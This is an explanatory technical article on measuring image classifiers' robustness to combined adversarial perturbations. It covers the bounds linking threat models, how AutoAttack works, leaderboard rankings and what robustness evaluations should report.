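An attack can only show that a model is at most so robust, and a proof can only show that it is at least so robust. Scores from different threat models limit one another in a similar way. If one reachable set contains another, every image that fails within the smaller set also fails within the larger one. Write acc for true robust accuracy, the share of test images for which nothing in the reachable set causes an error. If A and B may both leave an image unchanged, then

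$$\text{acc}(B\circ A)\ \le\ \text{acc(shared budget)}\ \le\ \text{acc(union)}\ \le\ \min\{\text{acc}(A),\text{acc}(B)\}.$$

A model that is robust to a composition is also robust to each of its parts, but the reverse is not guaranteed. Robustness to two perturbations in one order guarantees robustness in the other order only if the first order can produce every input that the second can. A warp followed by noise can produce every input that noise followed by a warp can, so robustness to the former guarantees robustness to the latter. For contrast and noise, robustness in either order does not guarantee robustness in the other.

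The separate scores do put a floor under the union. An image that fails under the union must fail under A or B, and an image that the model misclassifies from the start fails under both, so

$$\text{acc(union)}\ \ge\ \text{acc}(A)+\text{acc}(B)-\text{clean accuracy}.$$

The union-trained network of Rowe and colleagues was 84.72% accurate on unaltered images, 54.77% under noise and 77.39% under RT. Its accuracy against the union therefore had to lie between 47.44% and 54.77%, and was measured at 53.65%. Composition has no such lower bound, because it can fool the model on images that the model classifies correctly under each perturbation alone. The same network was only 20.43% accurate under RT followed by noise.

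What an evaluator can infer also depends on whether the score comes from an attack or a proof.

| Evidence | What follows for noise alone | What follows for a composition that includes the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Attack with noise leaves 50% | at most 50% | at most 50% |
| Attack with the composition leaves 50% | nothing | at most 50% |
| Proof for noise covers 50% | at least 50% | nothing |
| Proof for the composition covers 50% | at least 50% | at least 50% |

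The second row is consistent with the fact that true accuracy under noise alone can't be lower than under the composition. The composed attack may have missed errors, so true accuracy may be well below 50% for both the composition and noise alone.

Hsiung and colleagues found that combined attacks could leave higher accuracy than noise alone on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They attacked a network they had trained on chains of six perturbations. AutoAttack, using only noise, left 38.2% accuracy. All six perturbations in random order left 39.0%, and hue, saturation and noise left 48.7%, even with a scheduled order. The true accuracy under either combined attack cannot exceed 38.2%, because both attacks could have used the noise alone.

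Changing the attack algorithm can reverse the ranking of two networks within one threat model. Under 20 steps of PGD, the same network scored 54.1% and a network trained only against noise scored 53.3%. Under AutoAttack, the first network scored 38.2% and the noise-trained network scored 44.2%.

### What AutoAttack tests

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed AutoAttack because many published defences had beaten only weak searches. It runs four searches within one ball of noise:

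- PGD with the usual loss and a step size that halves when progress stalls;
- the same version of PGD with a different loss;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error;
- Square Attack, which uses the model's outputs but not its gradients.

The second loss is there because the usual one can fail on a very confident model. Suppose a classifier gives three labels the scores 5, 3 and 1, and the first label is correct. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes none of its decisions. But the probability of the correct label is then so close to 1 that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. In its basic form, Croce and Hein's alternative is

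$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where z_y is the score of the correct label and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. It equals −0.5 before and after the multiplication. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model with this problem. Its gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and dividing its scores by a constant was enough to make PGD far more effective.

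"Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks" tests AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and more than 10% lower for 13 models. The paper proposes AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

Each of AutoAttack's four attacks starts from the original images that the earlier ones failed to break. Their perturbations are therefore not composed, although Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) write in *RobustBench* that the attacks run "sequentially". Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, counted the queries (forward or backward passes through the model) that AutoAttack used. It used 192 on a model with 0.0% robust accuracy, where hardly any images were left for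 the later attacks, and 6,687 on a model with 67.8%.

AutoAttack never rotates or recolours an image, so adding more searches to it would make its score for noise more accurate but still leave composition untested. Its score is, however, an upper limit on a model's accuracy against any composition that includes the same noise at full budget. The best AutoAttack score on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard is 75.28%, according to Bunzel, so no model there can score higher than that against such a composition.

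AutoAttack can miss errors, so if another attack leaves lower accuracy, RobustBench also lists that figure as the best known. For the top CIFAR-10 model in 2021, AutoAttack left 66.58% accuracy and the best known figure was 66.56%. RobustBench's separate leaderboard for common corruptions, such as fog, averages accuracy over corruption types and severities, with no attacker choosing the worst one. If two corruptions each leave 80% accuracy, their average is 80%, but accuracy against their union could be as low as 60% if they fool the model on different images.

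### Ten images and five scores

Suppose a model classifies ten unaltered images correctly, and every search finds a perturbation that fools the model if one exists. Perturbation A alone fools the model on image 1, and B alone fools it on image 2. Applying A and then B fools it on images 1 to 4, while applying B and then A fools it on images 1, 2 and 5.

| Setting | Images that fail | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
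| Union of A and B | 1, 2 | 80% |
| A, then B | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| B, then A | 1, 2, 5 | 70% |
| One random order per image | 1, 2, and each of 3, 4 and 5 half the time | 65% expected |
| Worst order for each image | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 50% |

A paper could truthfully report any of these as the model's robust accuracy "against A and B".

The right score depends on who controls the order of the perturbations. If a phone always straightens a photograph before compressing it, the order is fixed, so the worst order for each image is irrelevant. Someone who edits a picture before uploading it can choose a different order each time, so the worst-order score of 50% applies.

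An attacker who must use one order for all ten images would apply A first, leaving 60% accuracy. If the attacker instead chooses an order for each batch, the result depends on how the evaluator grouped the images. If images 1 to 5 are in the same batch, the best choice still leaves 60%. If images 1, 3 and 4 are in one batch and images 2 and 5 in another, the attacker applies A first to one batch and B first to the other, and accuracy falls to 50%.

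Expected accuracy also depends on how many random orders the attack tries on each image. It falls from 65% with one order to 57.5% with two and 50.9% with five, which is almost the same as under the worst order. Hsiung and colleagues' random attack probably also gets several tries, so its results are closer to a worst-order score than you would expect from the word "random".

The first three scores already limit the last one. Images that fail under the union fail in both orders, so adding the failures of the two orders counts them twice. Hence

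$$\text{acc(worst order)}\ \ge\ \text{acc}(B\circ A)+\text{acc}(A\circ B)-\text{acc(union)},$$

which here is 60 + 70 − 80 = 50%. The upper limit is 60%, the lower of the two fixed-order scores.

If A were a rotation and B were noise, image 5 could not behave as it does in the example. The two reachable sets would be nested, so the image would have to fail in both orders. If an experiment with these perturbations finds such an image, its search has missed an error.

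### Do composed attacks rank models differently?

Hsiung and colleagues took the top ten models on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ℓ∞ noise and ranked them again under composed attacks. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

| Rankings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack and composed attack, random order | 0.36 |
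| AutoAttack and composed attack, scheduled order | 0.38 |
| Composed attack, random and scheduled order | 0.16 |

They concluded that evaluations limited to ℓp noise may be incomplete and biased. The third correlation undermines the use of the first two as evidence for this. The two composed attacks apply the same perturbations and differ only in how they choose the order, yet their rankings agree less with each other than with AutoAttack's. If a correlation of 0.38 shows that AutoAttack is a poor guide to composed robustness, a correlation of 0.16 shows that one composed attack is an even poorer guide to the other.

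Ten models are also too few to determine which of the three correlations is lowest, or whether any of them differs from zero. The approximate 95% interval is −0.3 to 0.8 for the correlation of 0.38, and −0.5 to 0.7 for the correlation of 0.16. A correlation of 0.38 means that a model's two ranks differ by about 3.2 places (as a root mean square), compared with about 3.7 places for 0.16 and about 4.1 for a random shuffle.

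It is unclear what the 0.16 measures. In *CARBEN*, Hsiung and colleagues instead gave 0.16 as the correlation between AutoAttack and the five semantic perturbations, and 0.38 as the correlation with all six perturbations. If those labels are correct, the 0.16 is unrelated to random and scheduled orders, and the small sample is the only reason to doubt their conclusion.

Their other results make the *CARBEN* labels more plausible. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* scores twelve CIFAR-10 models under both random and scheduled orders, and the two rankings are nearly identical. Their correlation is about 0.98 for all six perturbations and above 0.99 for the five semantic ones. But those twelve models differ widely, from undefended networks to networks trained on combinations. Ten leading noise-trained models probably have much closer scores, so small errors in the search could reorder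 them, and a correlation of 0.16 remains possible.

The top of *CARBEN*'s own CIFAR-10 leaderboard is better evidence that AutoAttack scores don't predict composed robustness.

| Model | AutoAttack | Five semantic | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on combinations | 41.92% | 70.33% | 21.70% |
| WideResNet trained on noise, with generated images | 56.85% | 22.21% | 6.56% |
| Larger WideResNet trained on noise, with more generated images | 66.10% | 17.37% | 4.88% |

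AutoAttack and the composed attack rank these three models in opposite orders. The first model's lead of 15 points is too large to be a chance result of the search, but the people who designed the composed attack also trained that model to resist it. The table shows that a high AutoAttack score does not make up for a lack of training on combinations. We can't tell from it, however, whether models trained only on noise tend to do better against combinations when their AutoAttack scores are higher.

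### Whether the correct label survives

RobustBench uses established noise budgets, which researchers chose so that the correct label should stay the same. Those budgets account only for noise, and combined perturbations can make an image unrecognisable even when each one alone would not.

Take a night photograph in which no pixel value exceeds 0.28. Multiplying the contrast by 0.7 makes it darker but keeps every detail. A brightness shift of −0.2 blackens much of it but leaves the brightest pixels at 0.08. If the contrast step comes first and the brightness step second, the brightest pixels fall to 0.196 and then to 0, and the whole picture is black. Both changes are within the budgets of Hsiung and colleagues, but no classifier could be expected to label the result. (In the reverse order, the brightest pixels would end at 0.056, so some of the picture would remain.)

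A model looks less robust than it is if errors are counted on altered images that no longer have their original labels, and more robust if the search for adversarial perturbations is weak. A score under composition is therefore guaranteed to be an upper bound on the model's true robustness only if the altered images that caused the errors still have their original labels.

Jordan and colleagues used two automatic measures of image difference to test how visible their combined perturbations were. LPIPS compares how strongly the two images activate the internal layers of an image classifier. SSIM compares their local brightness, contrast and structure. The table shows results for the network they trained on noise combined with flow. They multiplied LPIPS by 1,000 and 1 − SSIM by 100 for readability, and higher values of either mean more visible changes.

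| Noise (levels out of 255) | Flow (pixels) | Accuracy | LPIPS distance | 1 − SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 36.09% | 2.83 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 22.81% | 2.63 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 28.20% | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 24.30% | 5.00 | 3.63 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 9.74% | 4.13 | 2.75 |

Adding 0.4 pixels of flow to the noise lowered accuracy by more than 13 points and made the changes slightly less visible by both measures. The strongest combination was more visible than noise alone, at 4.13 compared with 2.83, but less visible than flow alone. So the extra errors from combining noise and flow do not come only from more visible changes.

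Allowing the attack more options could reduce the distance because the distances are averages over the images it found, and it searched for errors rather than large changes. With flow available, it could apparently cause errors while altering the picture less. The maximum distortion allowed can only increase as the budget grows, but the averages give no information about that maximum.

In a second experiment, Jordan and colleagues removed the budgets and searched for images that fooled their noise-trained network with the smallest possible LPIPS distance. The attack succeeded on every image both with noise alone and with noise and flow, which makes this comparison fairer in one respect. The average distance was 0.231 with noise alone and 0.158 with flow added, about a third lower. But noise without a budget can turn any image into any other, so adding flow gave the attacker no new images,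 and the lower distance must come from an easier search.

Neither measure can show whether the correct label has changed. One extra pen stroke can turn a 1 into a 7 with little effect on the rest of the picture, while a recoloured car is still a car. LPIPS also relies on a neural network, so an attacker who minimises it may find changes that barely affect the LPIPS score but that a person would notice. The average distance can also be low even when a few images are unrecognisable.

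To test this directly, an evaluator could mix the altered images that fooled the model with unaltered ones, ask people to label them, and count an error only if most people still gave the original label. Before running any attack, the evaluator could also have people label images at the extremes of every budget to check whether the limits are too generous.

### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly improved the measurement of robustness to one perturbation at a time. Scionis and colleagues still describe AutoAttack as the de facto standard, and they mainly criticize benchmarks for using a single budget. When they ran AutoAttack at a range of budgets, the rankings changed considerably. Across the range, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places under ℓ2 noise, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under ℓ∞ noise.

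Their remedy is to plot accuracy against the budget and compare whole curves. With two perturbations, the curve becomes a surface with one axis for each budget. Jordan and colleagues plotted such a surface for noise and flow.

Scionis and colleagues also built new ensembles from the attacks that gain the most per query. This resembles the approach in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), which automated the choice of attacks at a single budget. On one ImageNet model under ℓ2 noise, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 20.3%, while the new ensemble reduced it to 15.5% with 12,000 queries. Under ℓ∞ noise, AutoAttack remained slightly stronger at the usual budgets, by an average of 0.2 points on the 13 models set aside for testing.

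Each norm has its own ensemble and ranking, and the rankings differ a lot. The best CIFAR-10 model for ℓ∞ noise is in the bottom half for ℓ0 (which counts the changed values), ℓ1 and ℓ2. A model that Maini and colleagues trained against the union of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ noise came third for ℓ1 but 15th for ℓ∞. Semantic perturbations are left for future work.

Scionis and colleagues suggest saving computation by rejecting a new defence if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below an older defence's curve after 12,000. More queries can only lower the new curve, so the measured order will not change. But both curves are upper bounds, and a stronger attack might lower the older one below the new one. The comparison is a sensible way to decide which defence to keep testing, but it does not prove which is more robust.

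The 2026 evaluation by Wang and colleagues covers many more kinds of change, but it still applies each of its 21 attacks to a separate copy of the image. On CIFAR-10, the three noise attacks have a weight of 6 each and the other 18 have a weight of 1, so noise accounts for half of the average. Wang and colleagues also adjusted the strength of the semantic attacks until most of them left a reference model with between 20% and 60% accuracy. This makes the attacks similarly difficult but does not ensure that the original label is still correct for the changed image. Wang and colleagues list combined perturbations as a direction for future research.

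Some current tools apply several changes to one image. TESTNAV, for example, applies four corruptions in a fixed order. None of these 2026 evaluations reports accuracy under the order that lowers it most.

### What an evaluation should report

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) finds that even tests of single attacks lack common standards for models and metrics, for checking that attack code is correct, and for giving attacks equal computation. Some public libraries contain reimplemented attacks that nobody has compared with the original code, and these can be weaker or contain bugs. A test of combined perturbations needs the same information and several further details:

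- **Types.** The formula for each perturbation, including how the software interpolates and fills empty corners.
- **Budgets.** The limit on each perturbation, whether the attacker can use all of them in full, and how the evaluator checked that the label survives.
- **Order.** The order of application, who chooses it, and whether the choice is made for the whole test set, each batch or each image.
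- **Search.** Whether the attack chooses parameters in turn or jointly, in what order, and with which algorithm and loss.
- **Tries.** The numbers of steps, restarts and orders tried, and the total number of passes through the model.
- **Clipping.** Whether the software clips pixel values after every perturbation or only at the end.
- **Early stopping.** Whether an image counts as an error as soon as any intermediate version fools the model.

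For example, an evaluator might write, "We rotated each image by up to 10° and then added ℓ∞ noise of up to 8/255, always in that order and with the full budget available for each. For each of 41 angles, we ran 20 steps of PGD from one random start, clipped the pixel values after each step, and counted an error if the model misclassified any image along the way." Another researcher could repeat the test from this description, but not from "robust accuracy under rotation and noise" alone.

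Publishing which images failed under each attack, including each perturbation by itself, also helps. In the ten-image example, a reader with those lists could work out all five accuracies, whereas a reader with only the union and fixed-order scores could tell only that the worst-order accuracy is between 50% and 60%. The lists would also correct the SVHN results without running more attacks. Any image that noise alone can break counts as an error for every composition that includes noise, so the 48.7% for hue, saturation and noise would fall to 38.2% or lower.
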